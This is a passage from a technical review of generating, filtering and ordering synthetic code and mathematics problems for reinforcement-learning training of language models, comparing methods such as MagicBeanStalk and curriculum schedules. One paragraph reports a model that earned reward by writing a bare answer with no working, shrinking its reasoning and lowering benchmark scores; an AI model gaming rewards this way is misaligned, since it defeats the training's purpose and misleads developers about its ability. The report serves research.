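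Eight attempts also give only a rough idea of difficulty. Chakma and colleagues tested the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 mathematics problems, calling a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. They then estimated how well two lists of hard problems would agree if both came from the same model and only the random sampling differed. They measured agreement as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The predicted agreement was 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 took about 40 attempts, and 0.90 would take an estimated 242.

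The "never solved" label was especially unreliable. Of 218 problems set aside because the model had earned no reward on them during training, it later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts.

It is less clear whether such errors harm training. Chakma and colleagues compared two ways of removing hard problems, one of which discarded 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%. The resulting models scored within one point of each other, although the experiment could not reliably detect a difference that small. Rough labels may be good enough for filtering thousands of problems at once, even if they are unreliable for any single problem.

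### Revising a problem over six turns

Filtering can only choose among existing problems. Sancaktar and colleagues instead let the teacher adjust each problem after seeing how the student did. The student attempts the first version 32 times. The teacher then receives the problem, the pass rate, and examples of successful and failed programs, and writes a new version. It is instructed to make the problem harder if the pass rate was above 65% and easier if it was zero. This continues for six turns per seed. The teacher's weights never change, and at each turn it sees only the latest version and the student's results on it.

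The team also tried 8 attempts per version but found the pass rates too noisy. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate is typically off by about 18 percentage points with 8 attempts and 9 with 32.

A filter then keeps versions with pass rates between 0.01 and 0.97. With 32 attempts, the lowest nonzero rate is 1/32, or about 0.03, and the highest rate below one is 31/32, or just under 0.97. The filter therefore removes exactly the versions that the student always or never solved.

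The dice problem from the previous section went through this loop. The student had solved it in 7 of 8 attempts, so the teacher made it harder by limiting the number of dice. Without a limit, six combinations add up to 8 (2+2+2+2, 2+2+4, 2+3+3, 2+6, 3+5 and 4+4). With at most two dice, only the last three remain.

The old solution kept one count for each sum, which is no longer enough because it doesn't record how many dice each combination uses. The new solution keeps a separate count, dp[s][k], for each sum s and number of dice k. For each face, it adds dp[s − face][k − 1] to dp[s][k], and at the end it adds up the counts for all permitted values of k. The student solved this version in only 2 of 8 attempts, a pass rate of 25%. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of either rate, but a drop from seven successes to two would seldom happen by chance.

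After filtering, the loop gave about four times as many usable problems as the same number of independent single-turn attempts per seed. In the loop, the teacher could repair formatting errors and simplify tasks that were too hard. But problems that come from one seed often resemble each other, as the two dice problems do, so variety may not have grown as much. The loop also did not even out the difficulty, and most of the problems that passed the filter were fairly easy for the student.

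The larger weakness is that the student was not one of the target models. It was GPT-OSS 120B in low reasoning mode, the same model as the teacher but with less thinking before each answer. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives it a score of 56.3% on AIME 2024 in that mode. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, measured 8.75% for Qwen3-4B-Base before any reinforcement learning. The comparison is crude, because Qwen3-4B-Base is half the size of the target model Qwen3-8B and the test is in mathematics, but the student was almost certainly much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter target models.

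The target models would therefore have lower pass rates than the recorded ones. If the student solves a problem half the time and the target model solves it 5% of the time, the chance of a mixed group falls from 99% to 34%. The filter also keeps problems that the student solves occasionally but the target model never does, and discards problems that the student always solves but that might have been the right difficulty for the target model.

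The ranking of problems from easy to hard probably carries over better than the pass rates. Sancaktar and colleagues expect further gains from putting the actual target model in the loop.

### Taking hard problems apart

MagicBeanStalk, Lu and colleagues' method, uses the target model for its final check and starts from the problems that filtering would throw away. A problem that the target model never solves produces no update, but its solution shows which steps the model is missing.

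To test that idea, the team took 98 problems that GPT-OSS 120B had failed in all its attempts. For each one, a teacher wrote a simpler problem that needed some of the same steps, and the model read the simpler problem's worked solution before trying the hard problem again. It then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its mean accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. The 9.5% recovery rate mentioned above suggests that fresh attempts alone would explain only a small part of this gain. A judge model checked that the simpler problems did not give the solutions away.

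The construction works from the top down and then back up:

1. A teacher splits a hard problem into at most three easier ones, and may split those again, up to three levels deep.
2. Student models try the original problem with the solved parts as examples. If the examples help none of them, the teacher has to find another split.
3. For each of the simplest parts, the teacher writes harder variants.
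4. It combines these variants into a new problem, following the pattern by which the old parts made up the old problem.
5. The target model attempts the result 8 times, and the problem stays only if the results are mixed and at least one correct answer ends within the response limit.

As a made-up example, suppose the hard problem asks how many whole numbers n below 1,000 have a digit sum of 10 and make n(n + 1) divisible by 7. One part asks which remainders on division by 7 are allowed, and the other asks how many numbers below 1,000 have a digit sum of 10. Harder variants might replace 7 with 35 in the first part and require all the digits to be different in the second. The combined problem then asks for numbers that meet both new conditions. It needs the same kinds of steps as the original, but changing a few numbers in the original text would not produce it.

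Small checks support two of the steps. In one, only 6 of 22 otherwise valid splits helped a student solve the original, so the test in step 2 rejects many splits. In the other, with 10 seeds, asking the teacher for harder variants produced usable problems for 3 seeds, compared with 1 for ordinary variants. When Lu and colleagues did not ask for harder variants, the teacher tended to write easy paraphrases.

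The main comparison used about 1,250 problems that GPT-OSS 120B had failed in all eight attempts with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The alternative was direct prompting, in which the teacher is given the hard problem and its solution and writes new problems from it in a single step.

| | Direct prompting | MagicBeanStalk |
|---|---|---|
| New problems written | 2,494 | 3,370 |
| Share with mixed results | 36.8% | 55.4% |
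| Share also solvable within the limit | 31.7% | 42.8% |
| Seeds with at least one usable problem | 43.8% | 74.7% |

This works out at roughly 1.2 usable problems per seed for MagicBeanStalk and 0.6 for direct prompting.

However, MagicBeanStalk also uses far more tokens per problem. To account for this, Lu and colleagues ran a second comparison with 64 seeds, letting direct prompting continue until it had used at least as many tokens as MagicBeanStalk, about 220,000 per seed. Direct prompting then found a problem of suitable difficulty for 56 seeds, compared with 48 for MagicBeanStalk. So MagicBeanStalk's higher yield in the table could largely come from extra computation.

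MagicBeanStalk has a clearer advantage in how new its problems are. A judge model rated whether each problem was more than a reworded seed and whether it still needed the seed's main steps. With equal computation, MagicBeanStalk turned 28 seeds into problems that met both conditions and had the right difficulty, compared with 13 for direct prompting. The training results, discussed later with real data, also favour MagicBeanStalk.

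### Following the model as it improves

A problem that suits the target model before training may be too easy a few hundred steps later. Koyluoglu compared choosing suitable problems once, before training, with updating the choice throughout. The updating method groups problems by their initial pass rate, tracks which groups currently give the most varied rewards, and draws mainly from those. Choosing once achieved only half to two thirds of the gain from updating.

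Another widely used remedy, DAPO, generates rollouts and then discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. It also adapts as the model changes, but it needed 2.1 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy.

Programs that generate problems allow a more direct kind of control. Xu and colleagues turned contest programming questions into 2,739 task types, each with a setting for size, such as the length of a list. After each training step, they adjust the difficulty level d of a task type according to the target model's own accuracy:

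$$d_{t+1} = d_t + \beta\,(\text{accuracy}_t - \tau)$$

Here τ is the target accuracy and β sets how quickly the level changes. The level stays between 0 and a fixed maximum. At level 2.3, a batch of ten problems has three from level 3 and seven from level 2. When the team chose levels at random instead of using this rule, Qwen3-4B-Base scored lower on the validation tests.

Making a problem larger does not always make it require more reasoning, though. One of the paper's examples comes from a contest question in which the solver may reverse the signs of all the numbers in an opening stretch of a sequence, then in a closing stretch, and has to find the largest possible total. The generator printed in the paper draws only positive numbers, so reversing signs never helps and the answer is always the plain sum. Raising the level makes the addition longer, but the solver still doesn't need the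 idea behind the question. Xu and colleagues do check that the answers vary, but sums of random numbers also vary, so that check would not catch the fault.

### Training on one level of difficulty

Sancaktar and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training Qwen3-8B Base on sets of 3,036 synthetic code problems, each set at a single difficulty level. The student had solved the easy problems in 81% to 91% of its attempts, the medium ones in 41% to 59% and the hard ones in 5% to 16%.

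When the model was trained on easy problems, its scores rose quickly and levelled off early. With medium problems, they rose a little more slowly but ended as high or higher overall, and the model did better on the medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench. The team suspects that the early gains from easy problems partly reflect overfitting to simple kinds of question. With hard problems, the model improved much more slowly and stayed behind on code, but it was competitive with the models trained on easier problems on the two mathematics tests.

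The formula predicts the slow start on hard problems. If the target model solved such a problem only 1% of the time, about twelve groups in thirteen would be wasted. The formula can also explain why the medium set overtook the easy one. If the target model began with a pass rate near 50% on the easy set, that set would give the strongest updates at first. As the model improved, more of the easy groups would be entirely correct, and its pass rate on medium problems would move towards 50%. The paper does not report the target model's own initial pass rates, so this explanation is a guess.

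The mathematics result is harder to explain. Because only curves are available, it is best read as showing no clear difference between the difficulty levels. Still, the difficulty that gives the best code scores is not necessarily the best choice for mathematics.

Other studies appear to disagree about which level is best. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* uses mathematics problems for both training and testing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with an average of 36.1% on five tests. Training on medium problems raised this to 47.6% and training on easy ones to 43.0%, while training on hard ones lowered it to 35.5%. The full, unfiltered set gave 46.7%, so choosing medium problems helped only slightly more. The poor result for hard problems is not surprising, because "hard" meant no success in eight attempts.

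In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models on different tenths of GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and recorded how often the groups were mixed.

| Training problems | Qwen3-4B: mixed groups | Qwen3-4B: gain in points | Llama 3.1 8B: mixed groups | Llama 3.1 8B: gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 3.7% | 3.5 | 20.9% | 36.5 |
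| Medium tenth | 24.5% | 26.7 | 42.0% | 39.4 |
| Hardest tenth | 34.1% | 34.2 | 55.2% | 40.3 |
| Random tenth | 19.0% | 29.5 | 39.3% | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest problems helped both models most, but those problems also produced mixed groups most often. Grade-school problems are easy enough that these models could sometimes solve even the hardest tenth. Much of the conflict between the two studies therefore comes from their different uses of the word "hard". Llama gained 36.5 points even from the easiest tenth, so part of its improvement probably came from something simple, such as learning the expected answer format.

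*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also found an advantage in training on harder problems. The researchers sorted problems into five difficulty levels and trained one model on each. The models trained on the two hardest levels did best on a test that covered all five equally.

Hard problems carry another risk when the answer is a single number. The rare correct rollout may be a lucky guess, and training then reinforces guessing. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, the model earned its reward on one geometry problem by writing the answer, 40, with no working. After 58 steps of training on this problem alone, its average answer had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 score had fallen from 65.0% to 48.4%. Training on a different hard problem raised the score from 64.0% to 71.4%, so the effect varies greatly between problems. A program that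 has to pass several varied tests is much harder to guess, which may have protected the models that Sancaktar and colleagues trained on hard code problems.

The number of mixed groups doesn't fully explain how quickly a model improves on a problem either. Chakma and colleagues followed 156 mathematics problems that an earlier study had called unlearnable because the model sometimes solved them but hardly improved. The model did improve on them, but at about a third of the rate for problems the earlier study had called learnable. It also had fewer chances to learn from them, with an average of 2.1 mixed groups per problem in each run, compared with 3.1 for the learnable ones. But 35 of the 156 had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem, and the model was still slow to improve on them, for unknown reasons.

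## Mixing and ordering real and synthetic problems in training

Developers who combine real and synthetic problems have to decide how many synthetic problems to add, whether to train for longer, what mix of difficulties to use, and what order to show the problems in. These choices affect one another. For example, if developers add problems but no training steps, the model sees each real problem less often.

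### How often the model sees each problem

In their main experiments, Sancaktar and colleagues add 20,000 synthetic problems to 25,000 real ones and keep the number of training steps fixed. Synthetic problems then take up 44% of training, and each real problem comes up 56% as often (25/45) as it would in training on the 25,000 real problems alone. In the run with 81,000 real problems, each real problem comes up 31% as often (25/81) as it would with those 25,000 alone.

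Suppose the training budget is enough to show the model each of the 25,000 real problems ten times. With the same budget, the model would see each problem 5.6 times in the mixed set, 3.1 times in the set of 81,000, and 82 times in the set of 3,036 that the same team uses for some ordering experiments.

Tan and colleagues found no significant harm from up to 25 repetitions, so reducing repetitions from 10 to 5.6 should make little difference in itself. Any gain from the mixed set would therefore have to come mainly from the content of the new problems. A set of 3,036 problems would be repeated between 25 and 100 times, a range they did not test, and their model overfitted at 100. These limits could differ for code or for another learning rate.

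The alternative is to keep the number of visits per problem the same and make training 1.8 times as long (45/25). A higher score could then come from the extra training alone.

Extra training on synthetic problems does not guarantee a much higher score either. In *Question Begets Question*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,005 old AIME problems for 500 updates. The model then scored 11.53% on the 2025 and 2026 contests. They next had GPT-5-mini write about 5,000 variants and trained the model on those for another 2,443 updates. The average reward on the training problems rose from about 0.28 to 0.54, but the contest score rose only to 12.05%.

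### The tilt towards easy problems

As noted earlier, the filter that Sancaktar and colleagues used (pass rates of 0.01 to 0.97) left mostly easy problems. The set they later assembled for experiments on ordering gives an idea of the imbalance:

| Level | Student pass rate | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.85–0.97 | 10,000 | 40% |
| Easy-medium | 0.61–0.85 | 7,479 | 30% |
| Medium | 0.26–0.61 | 5,268 | 21% |
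| Hard | 0.10–0.26 | 2,220 | 9% |

The student solved 70% of these problems in more than 61% of its attempts. The round figure of 10,000 suggests that the team capped the number of easy problems. If so, the original set was skewed even more toward easy problems.

When Qwen3-8B trained only on synthetic problems, most of its gain on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench came from the easy questions, and its score on the medium ones fell. Training on the mixed set of 45,000 problems gave higher scores than training on the 81,000 real problems at every LiveCodeBench level except medium. Sancaktar and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to simple tasks. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly by training on a levelled version of the same set.

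Easy problems can dominate the updates even more than they dominate the set. Suppose the target model has pass rates of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 on the four levels, from easy to hard. The formula from the previous section, 14p(1 − p), then gives average total advantages of 3.50, 2.94, 1.26 and 0.27. When these are weighted by the shares in the table, the easy problems supply 54% of the total and the hard ones 1%. The pass rates are invented, but low rates on the hard problems are realistic because the target model was almost certainly weaker than the student.

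A mix weighted towards easy problems can sometimes work best. *NP-Engine* (2025) compares different mixes for training on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The best mix had easy, medium and hard problems in the ratio 5:4:1, combined with a curriculum. The model had a success rate of only 4% before training, so it probably needed many easy problems to get any reward.

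### Chains of related problems

Including easy problems in training might prepare the model for harder ones. To test this, Sancaktar and colleagues built 1,012 chains, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version of one task. They started from the hard version and had the teacher simplify it, because making an easy problem harder can produce artificial difficulty. The three levels had the same pass-rate ranges as in the single-difficulty experiments described earlier, centred on roughly 86%, 50% and 10%.

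One chain is about compass bearings. The easy problem is to find the smallest angle between two bearings, which is 20° for 350° and 10°. The medium problem is to find the smallest sector that covers a whole list of bearings. For 350°, 10° and 40°, the largest gap between neighbouring bearings is the 310° from 40° round to 350°, which leaves a sector of 50°. In the hard problem, a set of places is linked by directed connections, and the task is to find the smallest sector that covers each place's outgoing connections. A program for the hard problem therefore has to solve the medium one repeatedly, and programs for all three have to handle the jump from 359° to 0°.

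The comparison set had the same number of problems at each level and matching pass rates, but the problems came from unrelated seeds. This is a demanding comparison, since unrelated problems are also more varied. The team trained Qwen3-8B on both sets under three schedules:

| Schedule | Training steps | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 0–7,500 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Abrupt | 7,500–17,500 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
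| Abrupt | 17,500–40,000 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Gradual | 0–7,500 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Gradual | 7,500–17,500 | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Gradual | 17,500–30,000 | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| Gradual | 30,000–40,000 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| No curriculum | 0–40,000 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Under both curricula, the model solved more of the medium and hard training problems when they belonged to chains. Its solve rates were higher with the gradual schedule, which keeps easier versions in the mix for longer.

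Little of this carried over to the benchmarks. Chains brought a modest improvement under the abrupt schedule and had less consistent effects under the other two, especially in mathematics. All the differences were marginal. A model that has learned to handle the jump at 0° in the easy bearing problem can reuse that code in the hard one, which raises its solve rate on that chain but may not help with anything else.

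Besides their order, the three schedules also differ in their share of hard problems, which across all stages is 53% under the abrupt schedule, 36% under the gradual one and 33% without a curriculum. If the abrupt schedule gives a better model, the larger share of hard problems could be the reason. The comparison between chains and unrelated problems does not have this weakness, because both sets followed the same schedules.

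Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that mixing difficulty levels creates interference, and cite an experiment that shows this more directly. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 mathematics problems that it could hardly ever solve. In other runs, they added 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. With the mixed set, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but the share it could solve at least once in 32 attempts levelled off below the share reached by training on the hard problems alone. Adding problems that it solved about 60% of the time gave an even worse result.

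They also trained the model on just two problems, one easy and one hard. A closely related easy problem interfered less than an unrelated one, but the model still needed many more steps to solve the hard problem than when it trained on that problem alone. This fits the weak benefit of the chains. Showing the model the opening of a human solution to the hard problem helped more.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training only on hard problems raised pass@k, so the model could solve a wider range of problems. It also reports that prolonged training on hard problems made the model forget easier ones and lowered its average accuracy on MATH-500.

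### Starting with medium or hard problems

The usual curriculum goes from easy to hard. Sancaktar and colleagues noted that entropy falls during training, so a model that starts with easy problems may spend its most exploratory phase on problems it can already solve. They therefore compared the usual order with its reverse, using the larger set with four difficulty levels.

| Training steps | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
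|---|---|---|
| 0–10,000 | easy | hard |
| 10,000–15,000 | 75% easy, 25% medium | 75% hard, 25% medium |
| 15,000–25,000 | medium | medium |
| 25,000–30,000 | 75% medium, 25% hard | 75% medium, 25% easy |
| 30,000–40,000 | hard | easy |

A third schedule started with medium problems only. From step 17,500 it added 25% from the easy-medium level, and from step 20,000 it used that level alone.

Sampling all levels evenly throughout worked poorly because the easy problems accounted for most of the performance. Training from easy to hard gave fast progress and good scores on easy questions, but the model tended to do worse on harder ones. Starting with medium problems gave more balanced results and a higher score on the medium part of LiveCodeBench, but only limited gains on the hard part. After about 20,000 steps, when training moved to the easy-medium level, scores on medium and hard questions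 levelled off and in some cases fell slightly.

Starting with hard problems was slightly slower than starting with medium ones, and the results varied much more between the three training seeds. When successes are rare, a few lucky early rollouts can strongly influence the run.

The success of the medium-first schedule is hard to attribute to order alone, because the schedule also changes what the model practises by leaving out the easiest and hardest problems. Sancaktar and colleagues note that it may have no advantage over training on medium problems throughout. The levels also differ in size. In the easy-to-hard run, the 2,220 hard problems take up 28% of training and the 10,000 easy ones 34%, so the model sees each hard problem about 3.7 times as often as each easy one. The team draws no conclusions about mathematics from these schedules.

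### When order makes a difference

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They generated arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles whose difficulty depends on the number of facts, reasoning steps or characters. They trained six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on the lower levels and tested them on higher ones. With the number of updates fixed, none of the easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy or mixed schedules consistently beat random sampling.

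Mordig and colleagues compared random order with an easy-to-hard curriculum on one task, in which the model combines several given quantities. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B solved 4% of the problems with ten quantities, the highest level in the training set. After training, it solved 94% with either order. On problems with 16 or more quantities, which it had not trained on, it scored 53% with random order and 52% with the curriculum. The comparison was of final accuracy, so a curriculum could still make learning faster.

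Random order may work here because models can learn the easier problems in a mixed set first, then build on them to learn harder ones. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), models practise multiplying numbers of different lengths. With a smooth range of lengths and no set order, the models learned short multiplications first, which made longer ones learnable. With large gaps between lengths, the harder problems gave no signal for long periods, and some runs stayed stuck.

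This may also explain part of the conflict with Qu and colleagues, who mixed problems the model solved 30% of the time with problems it almost never solved, and included none in between. If so, filling the gaps between difficulty levels matters more than the schedule.

Bao and colleagues did find an advantage to ordering problems, but they used a different kind of curriculum. In each of 20 rounds, they took problems that the current model solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts and had GPT-5-mini write variants that tested the same skill in a new way. From these they chose 300 training problems, favouring those with a pass rate near 50%. A second run used the same 6,000 problems in shuffled order, also for 3,000 updates. The curriculum run scored 16.46% on the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, compared with 14.44% for the shuffled run.

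The curriculum's advantage over shuffled order comes from one training run per method. The reported spread comes only from repeating the test, so it does not include variation between training runs. After 2,400 updates, the curriculum run was slightly behind, at 13.58% against 13.79%, and it took the lead only in the last 600. The curriculum run also had an advantage besides order, because the method tailored each batch to its model at that point in training, whereas the shuffled run used problems made for a different model.

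The choice of seeds mattered more. When Bao and colleagues seeded the rounds with problems that the model solved only 1 to 7 times out of 16, the score reached 14.17% halfway through the run but ended at 11.35%, no better than with training on the original AIME problems. This result goes against the approach of Liang and colleagues, who choose seeds from the model's failures. However, the two methods differ in many other ways, and this comparison also has only one run per setting.

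### Choosing between subjects automatically

Developers who train a model on several domains also have to decide how often to use each one. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an algorithm decide during training. Their set has 1,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, code writing, logic, predicting program behaviour, questions about tables, and science. At each step, the algorithm picks one domain, and the model makes 4 rollouts on each of 64 problems from it.

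The method treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player has to find the best machine while still trying the others. Each domain gets a score

$$S = 0.2\,L + 0.8\,T$$

L is learnability, measured by the average size of the advantages, rescaled against recent values. It is high when many groups contain both successes and failures. T is transferability, which measures whether training on the domain is likely to help the other five.

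To estimate T, the algorithm compares gradients, the directions in which different domains push the model's weights. If training on one domain has gradient g and another domain j has gradient g_j, a small step of size η changes the loss on domain j to approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_j(\theta - \eta g) \approx \mathcal{L}_j(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g, g_j\rangle$$

Here θ stands for the weights. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product ⟨g, g_j⟩ is positive and the step also lowers the loss on domain j. The algorithm keeps a compressed running average of each domain's gradient, computes how well it aligns with the others, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. It samples domains with higher scores more often, and gives rarely used ones a bonus so that they still get sampled. The gradient comparison adds less than 1% to the training time.

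The averages below give each of the six domains equal weight and come from three training seeds.

| Schedule | Qwen3-1.7B: average | Qwen3-1.7B: MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 3B: average | Llama 3.2 3B: MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 34.4% |
| Random domain | 31.8% | 59.6% | 29.2% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics first, then the rest | 32.0% | 59.8% | 29.7% | 46.1% |
| Learnability only | 32.1% | 59.1% | 28.5% | 43.1% |
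| Learnability and transferability | 33.9% | 60.1% | 31.3% | 46.9% |

The full method had the best average on both models, 2.1 points above random choice, but on Qwen about 0.8 of those points came from one logic-puzzle test on which the random runs varied widely. AIME scores on Qwen stayed between 5.1% and 5.4% under all four schedules. In another Qwen test with unequal amounts of data (1,500 problems for mathematics and science, 500 for tables and program behaviour), the full method averaged 32.7% and random choice 30.8%.

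The algorithm used table problems most and mathematics problems least, but this did not lower the MATH-500 scores. The gradients for mathematics and code writing aligned poorly with those of almost every other domain, and worst with each other. By this measure, code-writing problems would be a poor choice for improving mathematics. But all the alignments were weak, and they predict only the effect of a single small training step. MATH-500 scores also rose despite so little mathematics practice, which suggests that the measure does not capture all of the carry-over.

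### What is known about the mixing ratio

There is much less evidence on the balance between real and synthetic problems than on the choice between domains. Sancaktar and colleagues tried only one ratio, 20,000 synthetic problems to 25,000 real ones. Their experiments can show whether that mix beats real problems alone, but not whether 5,000 or 60,000 synthetic problems would have been better.

Other developers have used very different proportions. In *Hermes* (2026), only 500 of the 5,739 mathematics training problems (8.7%) are synthetic. *$S^3$-R1* (2026) reports that a model learning to answer questions with a search tool made no progress on synthetic problems alone and did best on a mixture of real and synthetic ones. Sancaktar and colleagues did get gains from training on synthetic code problems alone, so the need for real problems seems to depend on the task and on the quality of the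 synthetic problems.

*When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026) compares several ratios of synthetic to real data under GRPO, but for speech recognition. With one hour of real speech, the word error rate was 24.6% with one hour of synthetic speech, 16.8% with 25 hours and 20.3% with 54. Without real speech, 25 and 54 hours of synthetic speech both gave 22.1%. So the extra synthetic speech did harm only when it diluted real speech. The best ratio, 25 to 1, is unlikely to apply to reasoning problems, but the experiment shows that a mix can contain too much synthetic data.

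A ratio that works in one project may not suit another, even if both train on code, because the number of problems is a poor guide to their influence. Synthetic problems make up 44% of the 45,000-problem set, but if 60% of them give mixed groups and only 30% of the real ones do, they supply 12,000 of the 19,500 mixed groups in each pass, or 62%. A practitioner can measure these shares with the target model before training and correct an obvious excess of easy problems. Finding the best number of synthetic problems to add still requires trial runs at several ratios, with the difficulty and the number of training steps held fixed.

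## Adding synthetic problems compared with adding real ones

A developer with 25,000 real problems who wants a larger training set can collect more real ones or have a teacher model write new ones. To find out which works better, the developer would train the same target model once with each set of added problems, keeping everything else the same, including the number of training steps and the tests. Ideally the two sets would also be the same size and have passed the same difficulty filter. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

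### More real code problems or a mixture

Sancaktar and colleagues come fairly close to comparing added synthetic problems with added real ones, using three runs on Qwen3-8B Base with the same number of training steps. The first run uses 25,000 real contest problems, the second uses 81,000, and the third uses 25,000 real problems plus 20,000 synthetic induction problems seeded with random code.

Increasing the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little improvement. The mixed set did better than the 81,000 real problems on LiveCodeBench overall and on its easy and hard questions, but not on the medium ones. The paper does not claim a similar advantage in mathematics.

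One run added 20,000 synthetic problems and the other added about 56,000 real ones, but this difference in size probably doesn't explain the result, because the smaller addition did better. A run with 45,000 real problems would also most likely have scored between the two runs on real problems, whose scores were close together.

The equal training budget does not include the computation used to make the synthetic problems. The six turns of revision take up to 192 attempts per seed by a 120-billion-parameter student. A developer who counted that computation might prefer to use some of it for more rollouts on the real problems.

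Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-32B also improved faster and more steadily on code when synthetic problems were added to the 25,000 real ones. Neither model was trained on 81,000 real problems, so the finding that adding synthetic problems works better than adding real ones comes from a single model.

Sancaktar and colleagues also compared synthetic problems seeded from solved contest questions with ones seeded from random code. They matched the student's pass rates on the two sets so that neither was easier. When they added the synthetic problems to real ones, those seeded from random code led to somewhat higher pass@1 and pass@10 on LiveCodeBench. When they trained on synthetic problems alone, the model improved slightly faster with those seeded from contest questions.

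The two results are compatible. The 25,000 real problems already cover contest material, so variations on them add less than problems drawn from other kinds of code. Without the real problems, the variations are the model's only practice with contest-style questions. But the differences are small, and the team describes the seed's overall effect as minimal. This is mainly good news for developers, because random code is much more plentiful.

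Runs on 20,000 synthetic problems alone matched the LiveCodeBench scores of runs on 25,000 real ones. Most of the gain came from easy questions, and scores on medium ones fell. The synthetic problems were therefore a usable substitute for the real ones, but not a better training set. The mixed set did better than either part alone, which suggests the two kinds of problem complement each other.

### Filtered real problems as the baseline

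Lu and colleagues ran a comparison in mathematics that includes a stronger real-data baseline. They trained GPT-OSS 120B on five sets of problems and averaged its pass@1 over eight mathematics benchmarks, with responses limited to 16,000 tokens. The model averaged 61.2% before training.

| Training problems | Average after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full real corpus (about 78,000) | 62.3% | 1.1 |
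| *Golden Goose* data, as released | 63.1% | 1.9 |
| Variants from direct prompting, filtered | 66.8% | 5.6 |
| Real corpus, filtered | 67.0% | 5.8 |
| MagicBeanStalk problems, filtered | 69.8% | 8.6 |

The filter is the usability check described earlier, which requires mixed results and a correct answer within the response limit. Applying it to the real corpus raised the gain from 1.1 to 5.8 points without adding any problems. Prompting a teacher directly for variants of hard problems did no better than that. MagicBeanStalk, which takes hard problems apart and builds new ones from the pieces, added another 2.8 points.

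Compared with the unfiltered corpus alone, both synthetic methods would have looked far better than real data. The directly prompted variants would have appeared 4.5 points better, even though they scored slightly below the best use of the real problems. Any claim that synthetic problems beat real ones should therefore be tested against filtered real problems.

The table has some weaknesses. The sets differed in size because each contained all the problems that passed the filter. The number of training steps could also differ, because the team stopped a run when its score on a held-out set of synthetic problems fell and did not recover within ten iterations. This rule may suit the runs trained on synthetic problems better than the run trained on real ones.

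It is also unclear how many attempts per question the scores are based on. The paper describes 16 for GPT-OSS 120B, but the six AIME scores for the untrained model, the full corpus and the *Golden Goose* data (70.0%, 63.3%, 80.0%, 56.7%, 80.0% and 60.0%) are all multiples of one thirtieth. One attempt at each of 30 questions would always give such scores, while averaging 16 attempts would rarely give six of them.

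If those rows come from single attempts, one lucky answer on AIME changes the eight-test average by 0.4 points. The full corpus's gain of 1.1 points would then amount to fewer than three such answers, and its difference from the *Golden Goose* data to two. Both differences are too small to be strong evidence, but the gap between the upper and lower halves of the table is still clear. In a second evaluation with three samples per question, the untrained model averaged 61.3%, the filtered real problems 67.1%, the direct variants 66.4% and MagicBeanStalk 69.6%. MagicBeanStalk's lead is therefore fairly secure at this response limit, though all the gains over the untrained model shrink or vanish at longer limits.

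### The same seeds and the same number of problems

To control for the unequal sizes, Lu and colleagues ran a separate comparison with 2,195 real problems. One run trained on those problems. The other two trained on roughly the same number of new problems made from them, one by direct prompting and the other by MagicBeanStalk. Each run made one pass through its data. The scores below are averages over four contests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, and the February and November rounds of HMMT, a student tournament run by Harvard and MIT. The last column gives the main runs' averages on the same contests, with the result for the filtered real corpus in the first row.

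| Training problems | Control with about 2,195 problems | Main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 65.3% | 65.2% |
| Direct prompting | 63.9% | 64.4% |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.2% | 68.9% |

The untrained model averages 55.8% on these contests. The control and main runs agree to within half a point, so the unequal set sizes probably had little effect on the main result.

The real problems were at a disadvantage in the control because the model never solved some of them, and those gave no update. The directly prompted variants had all passed a check for mixed results, meaning that the model solved them on some attempts and failed on others. Training on the variants still gave slightly worse results, so suitable difficulty was evidently not enough to make them more useful than their seeds.

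A likely reason is that many variants were too close to the originals. A judge model rated 300 new mathematics problems from each method on five-point scales for keeping the seed's main steps and for novelty. Only 3.0% of the variants scored at least 4 on both, compared with 19.7% of the MagicBeanStalk problems.

The two methods differ much less when the models are tested on the seed problems themselves. Lu and colleagues tested both models on the roughly 1,250 seeds. The untrained model had solved only 9.5% of these on a second try. The model trained on direct variants solved 23.2% at least once in eight attempts, and the one trained on MagicBeanStalk problems solved 25.0%. Training on a close variation of a hard problem seems to teach the model a good deal about that problem and similar ones, but less about problems from other contests.

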